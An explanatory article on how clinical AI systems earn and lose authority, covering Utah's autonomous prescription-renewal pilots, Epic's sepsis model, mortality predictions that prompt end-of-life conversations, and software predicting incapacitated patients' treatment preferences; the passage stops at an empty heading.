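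According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says the state expects companies to publish this comparison every quarter, along with the date of each promotion and the results that led to it. The comparison is useful because a 91% agreement rate with the AI looks less worrying if two doctors would agree with each other about as often.

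But software that agrees with doctors as often as they agree with each other isn't necessarily as safe. Two doctors might disagree about whether a year-old kidney test is recent enough, while the software might disagree with both about a dangerous combination of drugs. Each disagreement lowers the agreement rate by the same amount. The company's risk ratings of the disagreements help, although it would be better if someone else assigned them.

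### When agreement isn't enough

Independent adjudication is the next step for cases that experts could settle if they had all the facts. If outside doctors judged a few hundred of Doctronic's approved and disputed cases using the full medical records, they could find errors that the software and the company's doctors had both made.

Utah has started an independent evaluation, and its slides also mention third-party validation of the data that Doctronic reports. Checking the company's figures would reveal a miscounted agreement rate, but not a shared error unless the evaluators also looked at information that the software didn't have.

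The American College of Physicians has urged Utah's licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. The demand is reasonable if it means adjudicating a few hundred cases, but if it means ruling out very rare harms in advance, no pilot of this size could meet it, and neither could many ordinary medical practices.

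Some decisions can only be judged by what happens to the patient. Doctors may disagree about whether someone should stay on a blood thinner, and rereading the file won't settle it. Hospital records will show who later had a bleed or a stroke. With acne, photographs after three months can show whether the treatment worked. Outcomes take time to appear, and one bad outcome doesn't prove the decision was wrong, since some patients have a stroke even on the right drug.

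Claims that patients are better off with the AI need a randomised comparison. People who renew prescriptions through an app may be younger or better organised than those who don't, so they might have taken their tablets more reliably anyway. A state could offer AI renewals to a random half of eligible patients and compare how many in each group run out of medication. If 20% normally run out and the software reduces this to 15%, a trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

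A trial of that size would test Doctronic's main promise, but it would be far too small to compare rates of rare harm. The Kenyan researchers estimated that they would need about 139,000 people for such a comparison. Trials can therefore show enough benefit to justify moving a system up a stage, but they can't replace monitoring for harm.

These tests take money and doctors' time, so requiring all of them for every promotion would be excessive. Adjudicated cases are probably enough to let software renew low-risk drugs while doctors still review each renewal the next day. A randomised trial is much easier to justify when a state plans to remove case-by-case review for thousands of patients.

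### When the model changes after promotion

All of this evidence comes from one version of the software. After Doctronic's first results showed that the system escalated many cases unnecessarily, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Such a change would affect the borderline cases, so the 91% agreement rate might not hold for the tuned version.

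Utah's office has said it isn't rushing to make the software less cautious. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor, warned in a commentary that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption with less scrutiny than it first received, according to TechTarget. Doctronic's three-phase review plan counts patients and prescriptions but doesn't mention software versions, so a company could collect its first 200 cases with one model and the last 50 with another.

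American device law has a procedure for planned updates. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In its final guidance on such plans for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make a planned change without a new application if it follows the protocol.

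Suppose the maker of a retinal system expects to support a second camera. In its plan, the company could commit to testing the system with the new camera on 500 patients, comparing the results with a reading centre's, and releasing the update only if sensitivity stays above 85%. The regulator would approve the test once, before anyone knew the result.

This works well for changes the manufacturer can foresee and control, but less well when a service runs on another company's language model, which may change for reasons unrelated to medicine. A plan also covers only devices the FDA has authorised, so a state that lets software prescribe without that authorisation has to write its own rules for updates.

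One inexpensive test is to run the old and new versions on the same past cases. If they give different answers on 100 of 5,000 renewal requests, doctors need to judge only those 100 to tell whether the update made the software better or worse. The test can't find mistakes that both versions make. It is also less reliable for software that interviews patients, because the new version might have asked a question the old one never asked. After an update, such a system should go back to prior approval for a period with new patients.

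Restarting the full case count after every update would be too strict. A company that changed its model every two months but needed a year to collect its cases would never leave the first stage, and it would have a reason to stop updating, even to fix known errors. A better rule would match the retest to the change. A corrected drug list would require a replay of old cases, and a new underlying model would require a new supervised period.

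### The Epic sepsis model

A system can also perform worse than expected because a hospital's patients or working practices differ from those at the sites where its developer tested it. The best-known example is a model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic medical records. Hundreds of hospitals used it to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model warned clinicians but had no authority to treat patients.

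In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. It did so 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing.

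At the threshold the researchers examined, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, as the company recommends. If the model needs local tuning to work, that is a strong argument for testing it locally too, because results from other hospitals can't show whether the tuning succeeded.

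In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found a problem that matters even more for staged authority. When they counted only the predictions that the original model made before doctors began treating the patient for sepsis, the figure fell to 47%, no better than guessing. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered.

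A system like this can look accurate in shadow mode because clinicians are still making the decisions and the record contains evidence of them. If a hospital then let the system act without clinicians, that evidence would disappear and the system would lose much of its accuracy. A test before promotion should therefore use only information that would exist without the clinician.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing its definition of sepsis and recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't show how well the current version performs. Training at each hospital may well improve accuracy, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

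### Returning a system to closer supervision

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the Epic model in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was producing spurious alerts. Nobody had to take over decisions from the model because it had only given warnings.

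Utah's descriptions of its pilots, NICE's guidance and Cicero's bill do not set a level of agreement or error at which a promoted system must return to closer supervision. The 95% floor in Cao and colleagues' discharge-summary example is hypothetical.

Nolla's automatic return to prior approval comes closest to a rule for moving a system back a stage. It protects patients from a sudden failure, but a slow decline in the quality of the system's choices might never trigger it.

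If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations under its agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the company has no adequate plan, the agreement becomes void. Neither consequence depends on a particular error rate.

The office's general rule for these pilots is that a missed benchmark "stops the advance", which prevents promotion but doesn't move a system back a stage. If agreement with Legion's renewals fell to 97% during retrospective review, under this rule the software would stay in that phase and keep sending renewals to pharmacies before a doctor had seen them.

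Utah has had little opportunity to use a demotion trigger. Doctronic was still in the prior-approval stage in October 2026, and Nolla's pilot had only just begun. The state has already removed two drugs from Doctronic's scope, which is a mild form of demotion. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian report based on Associated Press coverage, says safety complaints led to the removals. Officials were therefore responding to concerns about particular drugs, and no error rate had crossed a preset limit.

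A numerical trigger wouldn't be hard to design. Suppose reviewers check 100 random cases a month and normally disagree with 3% of the system's decisions. The clinic could require prior approval again after any month in which they disagree with seven or more. If the system's performance hadn't changed, this trigger would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the true disagreement rate had risen to 8%, it would have about a 70% chance of catching the decline in the first month.

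Demotion should require less evidence than promotion. A mistaken demotion takes up some of doctors' time and delays patients, whereas leaving a faulty system in place can injure people. The clinic could quickly reverse the demotion if an investigation found nothing wrong.

Nolla's rule is workable because severe adverse events should be rare among people using acne creams. But among 10,000 people with heart disease, some will have a heart attack in any given month whatever the software does, so a rule triggered by every severe event would keep the system permanently under prior approval. A better rule would be triggered by events that a doctor thinks the software's decision might have caused, and also by a rise in the total number of events above what is normal for those patients.

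Demotion also requires enough available doctors. A clinic that spot-checks 10% of renewals would have ten times as many to review on the day it returned to prior approval. Doctronic's proposal mentions more than 100 physicians in Utah, so the company might cope. A smaller company might have to choose between delaying thousands of patients' medicines and leaving the faulty software running. A state could avoid this by requiring a company to show, before each promotion, that it has enough doctors on call to reverse the promotion.

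## Mortality predictions that prompt conversations about end-of-life care

In end-of-life care, hospitals use AI mainly to estimate which patients may die soon. The software calculates a patient's risk of death from their health record and, if the risk is high enough, reminds a clinician to ask what the patient wants from their care. It doesn't start or stop treatment. According to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress in serious illness.

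Doctors have trouble predicting mortality themselves. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which oncologists correctly identified fewer than half of the patients who would die within six to 12 months. Most people with cancer die without a documented discussion of their goals, partly because their doctors expected them to live longer.

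### From blood tests to a risk of death

The University of Pennsylvania's health system has one of the best-studied models. Parikh, Manz and colleagues developed it in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (2019), using the records of 26,525 people who had visited the system's cancer clinics in 2016. About 4% of these patients died within 180 days. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

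The researchers first turned each record into 559 numbers. These included the patient's age, how often doctors had coded each of 31 types of illness, and the lowest, highest and latest results of common blood tests. The method they later used in clinics, gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees. One tree might split patients by whether their latest albumin result was low and whether their cancer had spread. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors, and together the trees give a probability of death.

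The strongest predictors included the number of cancer diagnoses in the record, albumin (a blood protein that often falls in serious illness) and alkaline phosphatase (an enzyme that can rise when cancer reaches the liver or bones). The researchers also gave the model data on how often doctors had ordered tests urgently. Doctors who order urgent tests are often already worried, so the model may partly pick up their suspicions, as Epic's sepsis model seems to have done.

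According to Physician's Weekly, the model did not use the cancer's stage, its genetic variants or a standard rating of how well the patient copes with daily life. An oncologist usually knows all three, so she may have good reason to disagree with a prediction.

The hospital must then choose the predicted risk of death at which the software prompts a clinician. The Pennsylvania researchers used 30% in an early test at one practice, where clinicians assessed 171 flagged patients and judged 100 of them suitable for a conversation in the coming week. The model had given the other 71 almost the same average risk. Utah would call this a poor agreement rate, but the rate doesn't show whether the model or the clinicians were right. Doctors often misjudge how long patients will live, and these clinicians may also have thought that the coming week was the wrong time to talk.

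### What a serious illness conversation involves

The prompt is for a serious illness conversation, in which a clinician follows a structured guide to ask what the patient understands about the illness, what matters most to them and what treatment they would accept. For example, a woman whose lung cancer has spread might say that she wants more chemotherapy if it could help her live to see her daughter's wedding in June, but that she never wants to be on a ventilator. The clinician records her wishes so that a doctor treating her in an emergency can find them.

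The conversation doesn't commit her to stopping treatment, and it doesn't have to include the model's estimate. In an earlier randomised trial cited by Manz and colleagues, giving clinicians a guide like this reduced anxiety and depression among patients with cancer. The trial did not show that patients were more likely to get the care they wanted.

### The Pennsylvania trial

Manz and colleagues tested the prompts in nine cancer clinics between June and November 2019, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the new system but in random order, so clinics still waiting serve as the comparison. They divided the clinics into eight groups, none of which had the prompts for the first four weeks. Two more groups received them every four weeks after that. In the waiting clinics, the model ran but nobody saw its lists.

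Every Thursday, clinicians with the system received an email comparing their number of end-of-life care conversations with their colleagues'. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with visits the following week who had the highest predicted risk of dying within 180 days, excluding anyone whose risk was below 10%. On the morning of each listed patient's visit, the clinician received a text message suggesting a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out or someone had held one with the patient in the past two months.

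In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, by which time the trial included 20,506 patients.

| Visits with a documented conversation | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, first report | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| High-risk patients, first report | 3.6% | 15.2% |
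| All patients, 40 weeks | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| High-risk patients, 40 weeks | 3.4% | 13.5% |

The increase was large and lasting, although more than four in five visits with high-risk patients still had no documented conversation. How much the prediction itself contributed is less clear. The waiting clinics already received weekly emails comparing clinicians with their peers, so the main additions were the list and the text messages. A list drawn up by a nurse who knew the patients might also have worked. Conversations also became more common with patients the model hadn't flagged.

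The prompts may also have changed treatment. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or certain immune drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The University of Pennsylvania says research has linked such late treatment to poor quality of life and to side effects that can lead to hospital stays in the final days. After adjusting for the clinic and the period, Manz and colleagues estimated that the prompts reduced the odds of late treatment by 75%. Without adjustment, the odds fell by only about 30%, so the estimated effect depends heavily on the adjustment. Among high-risk patients alone, the reduction was not statistically significant.

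The researchers found no difference in hospital deaths, intensive care near death or hospice use. They didn't measure patients' distress or quality of life.

### Later trials and wider use

Adding more reminders has not produced another increase of that size. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports a trial of reminders for clinicians, patients or both, involving 4,450 patients at high predicted risk of death. Reminding both groups led to only a marginal improvement in documented conversations.

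*Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an intensive care trial that failed to achieve its main aim. The trial covered 3,500 hospital stays by seriously ill people who had been on a ventilator for at least two days. Clinicians received prompts in the electronic record to document their own six-month prognosis, whether they had offered comfort-focused treatment, or both. No model supplied the prognosis. Neither the length of stay nor the number of deaths in hospital changed.

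When prompts in the record covered only comfort-focused treatment, clinicians ordered it after 3.6 days instead of 4.5, and 10.9% of patients were discharged to a hospice, compared with 7.3% under usual care. These were two of 22 secondary measures, so either difference could be due to chance. The trial suggests that making clinicians think about prognosis isn't enough to change much in intensive care, though a prediction might have given them new information.

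Hospitals have adopted mortality models. A Pittsburgh health system built one that flags people with more than a 30% risk of death within 90 days, and *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes* used it to identify seriously ill patients across 21 hospitals. Epic sells an index that predicts death within a year. Several medical centres had already deployed it when *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) tested it on patients with metastatic cancer. The researchers knew of no earlier independent validation, which is surprising after the problems with Epic's sepsis model, even though the index is only advisory.

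### When 55 of 100 flagged patients live

In a spring 2019 test that did not show clinicians the Pennsylvania model's predictions, about 45% of the patients it flagged died within six months, a figure people often use to summarise its accuracy. *Prospective validation of a machine learning algorithm to predict short-term mortality*, a conference abstract by Manz, Chivers and colleagues, gives 44.5%. The published paper covered a slightly different group of 24,582 patients and reported 45.2% (confidence interval 41.3% to 49.1%), according to *Machine Learning Algorithm Predicts Short-Term Cancer Mortality in Outpatients* (D’Onofrio, 2020).

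Both results used a 40% threshold, whereas the trial used 10%. By the end of the trial's follow-up, 35.2% of the high-risk patients had died, so the 45% figure overstates how often the trial's prompts concerned someone who was about to die.

Even at the stricter threshold, 55 of every 100 flagged patients live more than six months. If a clinician handles the conversation badly, some of them will spend those months expecting to die. A patient might refuse a treatment that would have helped, give up work early or stop trusting her doctor. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 clinicians about a similar tool and found that they feared poor communication would distress patients.

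Not all of the 55 should count as false alarms. During the model's original development, one version flagged a group in which 51% died within 180 days and 64% within 500 days. A conversation in month one is early for someone who dies in month eight, but it isn't wasted. Healthier patients lose little from a good conversation about their priorities, as long as nobody tells them they have six months to live.

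Not having the conversation can do more harm to the other 45, who die. A man who would have chosen to be at home may spend his last two weeks having chemotherapy, or his family may have to decide about a ventilator without knowing what he wanted. The model also misses most of the patients who die. At the 40% threshold, it flagged only 2.5% of patients, or about 615 people, of whom about 278 died. Since 1,022 patients died in all, it flagged about 27% of those who died, and no prompt would have appeared for the rest.

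A lower threshold identifies more of the patients who die. The high-risk group in the trial included 56% of them, but the lower threshold also led to more prompts about patients who lived. That tradeoff seems good when a prompt leads to a conversation, but it would be terrible if the same prediction automatically led to less treatment. John Kang and his co-authors, in an editorial quoted by Physician's Weekly, similarly suggested that clinicians might prefer to use the model for conservative steps such as serious illness conversations, because it missed many deaths and many flagged patients survived.

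### Forecasts that help to cause the death they predict

Doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, as they might about whether a prescription was appropriate. But death is still an imperfect reference standard for mortality predictions, because a prediction can affect how long the patient lives.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 50% risk of dying within six months, although only 40 would die if they all received full treatment. Their doctors see the forecast and treat some of them less aggressively, and ten more die as a result. The hospital counts 50 deaths and concludes that the model is accurate, even though the forecast came true only because the doctors acted on it. Such an overestimate is plausible, since the published validation found that the Pennsylvania model overestimated risk for patients above 10%.

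The harm continues if the developer trains the next version on those records. They show that 50% of patients with low albumin and advanced cancer died, but the blood tests don't show that ten of those who died might have lived. The new model would therefore predict a 50% risk of death for similar patients, giving doctors even more reason to withhold treatment. Conversely, if a warning leads to better care and fewer deaths, the resulting data will make an accurate model appear to overestimate risk.

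Prompting a conversation makes this less likely because the patient has a say before anything changes. It can still happen, since a doctor who has just seen the patient's name on a high-risk list may describe further treatment less hopefully. Some patients will also choose comfort over a longer life. That isn't a failure of care, but their earlier deaths are still recorded as correct predictions.

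The researchers in Pennsylvania measured the reduction in late chemotherapy only among people who had died, so it can't show whether anyone died sooner than they otherwise would have. Comparing all deaths between randomised groups is a better test.

In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) compared deaths in clinics with and without automatic palliative care referrals. Within 24 weeks, 31.1% of patients died in clinics with the referrals and 32.7% in the others. This is reassuring, but with only 562 patients, the trial could have missed a real increase in mortality of about six percentage points.

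A hospital can measure how accurate the predictions are when nobody acts on them by hiding the forecasts for a random group of patients, as the Pennsylvania trial did in its waiting clinics. Doctors get no prompts for these patients, which may do harm, so a hospital would want to keep the group small. Without such a group, a promotion criterion that counted correct forecasts would be badly flawed, since the model's score could improve just because doctors had started acting on its forecasts.

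### A referral that goes ahead unless someone objects

The Pennsylvania model is at the advisory stage. It has less authority than most advisory systems because it suggests a topic for discussion without recommending or ruling out any treatment.

The trial of automatic referrals ran in 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee, with patients who had advanced lung cancer or certain digestive cancers. Each week, software used risk factors from palliative care guidelines to score patients' need for palliative care, rather than their risk of death. Research staff checked the patient's record, and the clinician then received a message saying that a referral to palliative care would follow. If the clinician didn't opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment.

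Clinicians could veto a referral but did not have to approve it, an arrangement Sheridan placed one level above required approval. They stopped 31 of 296 referrals. Of the remaining 265 patients, 99 did not agree to an appointment, so patients' choices limited the system more than clinicians' vetoes did. It is impossible to tell how many of the clinicians who did not veto a referral approved of it and how many had not read the message.

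In these clinics, 44% of patients saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% in the others. Among patients who died, 6.5% had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the other clinics, a borderline result. Patients' quality of life did not measurably improve, though only about half of those who answered the first survey answered again at 24 weeks.

Doctors at a University of Pennsylvania hospital had earlier piloted the same idea with a model that actually predicted mortality. If a patient's predicted risk of death within six months was high, a palliative care consultation went ahead on their second day in hospital unless the clinician opted out.

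In these two programmes, the software had slightly more formal authority than software that only prompts clinicians, because it could start a referral without their approval. It could only add an appointment or consultation, which takes nothing away from the patient's other treatment. None of the programmes described here let a mortality model withhold a drug, end life support or move a patient to a hospice, and none set a level of accuracy at which it could. Such decisions would also depend on what the patient wanted, which clinicians can't learn from a predicted risk of death.

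## Systems that predict what an incapacitated patient would choose

Suppose a man has a severe stroke and can't speak or follow a question. Within days, somebody has to decide whether to keep him on a ventilator. His doctors could look for an advance directive, a document in which he stated his wishes or named someone to decide for him. But *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reports that most people never write one and that many directives don't cover the situation that arises. The decision then usually falls to a surrogate, often his wife or an adult child, who should try to choose what he would have chosen (substituted judgment). Surrogates often guess wrong and find the responsibility distressing, so several research groups want to build software that predicts the patient's choice.

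### How often surrogates guess right

The best-known estimate of how often surrogates correctly predict a patient's treatment choices is 68%, from a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the 16 studies in the review used imaginary cases because an unconscious patient can't say whether a prediction is correct. Researchers asked patients who could still answer which treatments they would want in a given situation, such as a stroke that left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. They separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. The studies compared 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates.

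The 68% therefore measures how well surrogates predict a relative's answers to a questionnaire. In a real decision, they might do better because they know the details of the case, or worse because they are frightened.

Other studies give similar averages with a wide spread. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In a 1994 study covered by that review, earlier discussion of the patient's preferences was associated with a 29% increase in the surrogate's accuracy.

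Predictions can also be highly accurate overall but miss most of the patients whose wishes differ from the majority's. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answer. The surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so anyone who said "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Across the study's four scenarios, agreement was 76.5%, but it was never much better than chance once the researchers allowed for how common each answer was. Software that predicts preferences can likewise look accurate because most patients give the same answer.

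### From population surveys to a model of one person

Annette Rid and David Wendler, now both bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, made the first detailed proposal in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would start with a large survey. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, respondents would give their age, religion, education and other characteristics, describe their health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and say which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then relate respondents' answers about themselves to their treatment choices. For the man on the ventilator, it might estimate an 80% chance that he would refuse long-term ventilation, because four in five similar respondents said they would.

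A clinician would pass the prediction on to the surrogate. In an example conversation from Kusterbeck, who interviewed Wendler for an article on the idea, the clinician says that the tool predicts the patient would not want dialysis, and that the team plans to follow this unless the surrogate has reason to believe otherwise. A surrogate who had talked to the patient about dialysis could still direct the treatment, while one who had not could rely on the tool and feel less alone with the decision.

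This gives the system more authority than it seems to, because the prediction takes effect unless someone objects. The automatic palliative care referrals in Tennessee worked similarly, but they could only add an appointment.

Rid and Wendler later joined a larger group that proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). The group suggested further training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records, past treatment decisions and interviews recorded for the purpose. The model would still predict what the patient would choose, but it could also cite evidence. In one of the group's examples, it cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like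 his friend's father after a stroke.

Two years later, the group set out the limits of the system's authority in more detail in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). They describe the prediction as one more source of evidence for the surrogate and the medical team, who would remain responsible for the decision. Families could decline to use it, but the default would be to use it if the patient was known to have wanted that.

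In a third design, people teach the software their preferences through conversation while they can still make their own decisions. Researchers often call such systems AI surrogates, though the term also covers models trained only on records. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project in Singapore whose system takes users through medical scenarios to learn how they weigh a longer life against comfort, independence and the burden on others. The system then suggests a choice in a new scenario and shows which values led to it. The user sees all this first and can correct it. The project calls its system a "co-pilot" and presents it as an aid to deliberation.

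In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) considered giving such a system more power. They built a prototype called ACPAgent and asked 15 people what they would want it to do. The roles participants described ranged from teaching them about difficult choices to acting as a legal proxy if they lost capacity, either alone or with a human signing off each decision. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them, which makes the appeal of a proxy easier to understand. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's values over the years and speaks for them in discussions about care.

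### Do the predictions beat a relative's guess?

The largest test used conventional machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) drew on a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland and predicted whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers built one model from demographic data, a second from information likely to be in health records, and a third from more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best model was correct 70.6% of the time.

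That is a real advantage over the partners in the same sample, but it is barely above the 68% in the older review. How impressive it is also depends on how evenly participants were divided on CPR. If half wanted it, the model learned a good deal about individuals, but if two-thirds gave the same answer, always guessing that answer would have been almost as accurate.

Language models have so far reached similar figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the survey answers of real people who had had cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on health and cost. Given 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 53% when it was given only five answers.

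The method is hard to use where it would help most, because the model has almost nothing to learn from if a patient has never answered questions about treatment. A patient who has answered 28 detailed questions has already done much of the work of writing an advance directive. GPT-4 was also most accurate when the two options differed sharply, which is probably when families need the least help.

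Sim and colleagues' test of ACPAgent came closer to the decision a surrogate faces. Participants listed what mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided whether they would want CPR in each. ACPAgent, which ran on GPT-4o, showed them its recommendation and reasons only after they had decided.

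Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with ACPAgent's recommendations in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%), but participants gave their answers after reading the system's reasons. According to the individual answers listed in the paper, ACPAgent matched the choice a participant had made beforehand in only 56 cases (75%). In nine more, it recommended the opposite and the participant then agreed with the recommendation. Giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, though nobody could have known those answers in advance.

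From the second scenario on, ACPAgent received the participant's previous answers, and 57 of its 60 recommendations repeated the participant's last choice, which suggests it was mostly copying. Copying works well for someone who wants CPR in every situation or in none. But participants changed their answer 17 times from one scenario to the next, and ACPAgent got the new answer right only twice. One participant said it "just followed what I want". The Singapore project also reports 86.7% for an early prototype, but it cites this study, so the figure appears to be the same result and not a second test.

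Research on kidney allocation suggests that language models may be poor at learning a person's preferences from examples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney and asked them to predict more. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 76% to 82% of the time, so the examples contained enough information. However, the main attraction of the personalised predictor is that it can read a lifetime of emails, which a simple model can't do.

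Earp and colleagues are more hopeful because of a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. On a general social survey, the simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the study's score is not the share of answers predicted correctly. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that scores 85% matches only 68% of them. The survey also covered topics such as government spending, and someone's view of the budget may be easier to predict than whether they would accept a feeding tube.

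As far as the literature shows, no system that predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose has guided such a patient's care. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, states that none has entered clinical practice, and in February 2026 Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype. The nearest experiment with real patients tested advice. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, gave people with advanced cancer in an emergency department written advice from either a language model or a clinician. They report that the model's advice was no less effective in influencing the patients' preferences. Those patients could still speak for themselves, so the trial did not test whether software can predict the wishes of people who can't.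 It does show that software can change patients' wishes, which matters if the same software is supposed to record them.

### Whose reasons count

The original predictor would give the same estimate for the man on the ventilator as for any other man of his age, education and religion, and his own reasons would play no part in it. Critics argue that respecting someone who used to make his own decisions means relying on his own values, and that a correlation with his religion doesn't do that, even when it gives the right answer.

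Proponents reply that the realistic alternative is a surrogate who wrongly predicts the patient's choice about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues add that a family can honour a wish without knowing the reason for it. If a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, knowing this helps his family even if they never learn why.

The reply is strong if the purpose of substituted judgment is to give patients the treatment they would have chosen. A model that is five points more accurate will not persuade someone who thinks the grounds for the decision also matter. The disagreement mostly disappears if the patient asked for the predictor before losing capacity, because relying on group data would then be the patient's own decision.

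The personalised predictor is meant to satisfy both sides, since its evidence comes from the patient. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who went on to help build the Swiss models, doubted that it would. They argued that a language model can't understand a person's reasons the way someone who shared his life can, and that it might fall back on the most common opinion in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard the second problem as a technical one that testing can settle. On the first, they say that the system only has to supply useful information and that people can check the reasons it offers. People can easily check John's email, but it is harder to find out whether the email affected the model's prediction, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for an answer it reached in another way.

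*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a P4 is unnecessary if the patient left relevant statements, because the family can read them, and unhelpful if he left none, because the model then has no personal information and is no better than the group predictor. The article therefore proposes an AI system that finds the patient's statements and shows them to the people deciding.

A search tool would be cheaper and much easier to check, and in many cases it would be enough. But much of the evidence lies between the two cases. Suppose John has a stroke and can't speak but can blink to answer yes or no. His email is relevant to this situation but doesn't settle it, so somebody still has to work out what he would have thought. A wife who has the email is at least as well placed to do that as a model. The case for a prediction is stronger when John has nobody who knows him, though a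 mistake is also less likely to be noticed then.

Critics have also questioned the use of social media posts, because people present a selected version of themselves there and few expect a post to affect whether they stay on life support. Earp and colleagues answer that people also present themselves favourably when they discuss future care with their families. They would prefer to use interviews and health records, let people exclude any source, and run the model on local computers so that private messages never leave the hospital.

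A practical objection is that hospitals would do more good by spending the money on advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning changes decisions at the end of life. They also like another group's suggestion that the predictor could draft a directive for a healthy person to correct. This is probably the best use anyone has proposed for it, because the only person who knows the right answer would check the prediction while she still could, and the corrected document would carry her own authority.

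A more fundamental problem is whether the software should predict what patients would say they want or what fits their deeper values. Suppose a woman always refused injections because needles terrified her, although she badly wanted to live. Earp and colleagues say the predictor should follow her deeper values, so her doctors should not withhold a drip that could save her. That seems right, but it undermines how researchers test these systems. Every test described here counts a prediction as correct if it matches what the person says they would choose. If predictions should follow deeper values instead, a mismatch might be an error or an improvement, and researchers would need an independent way to tell which.

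### Could a surrogate disagree?

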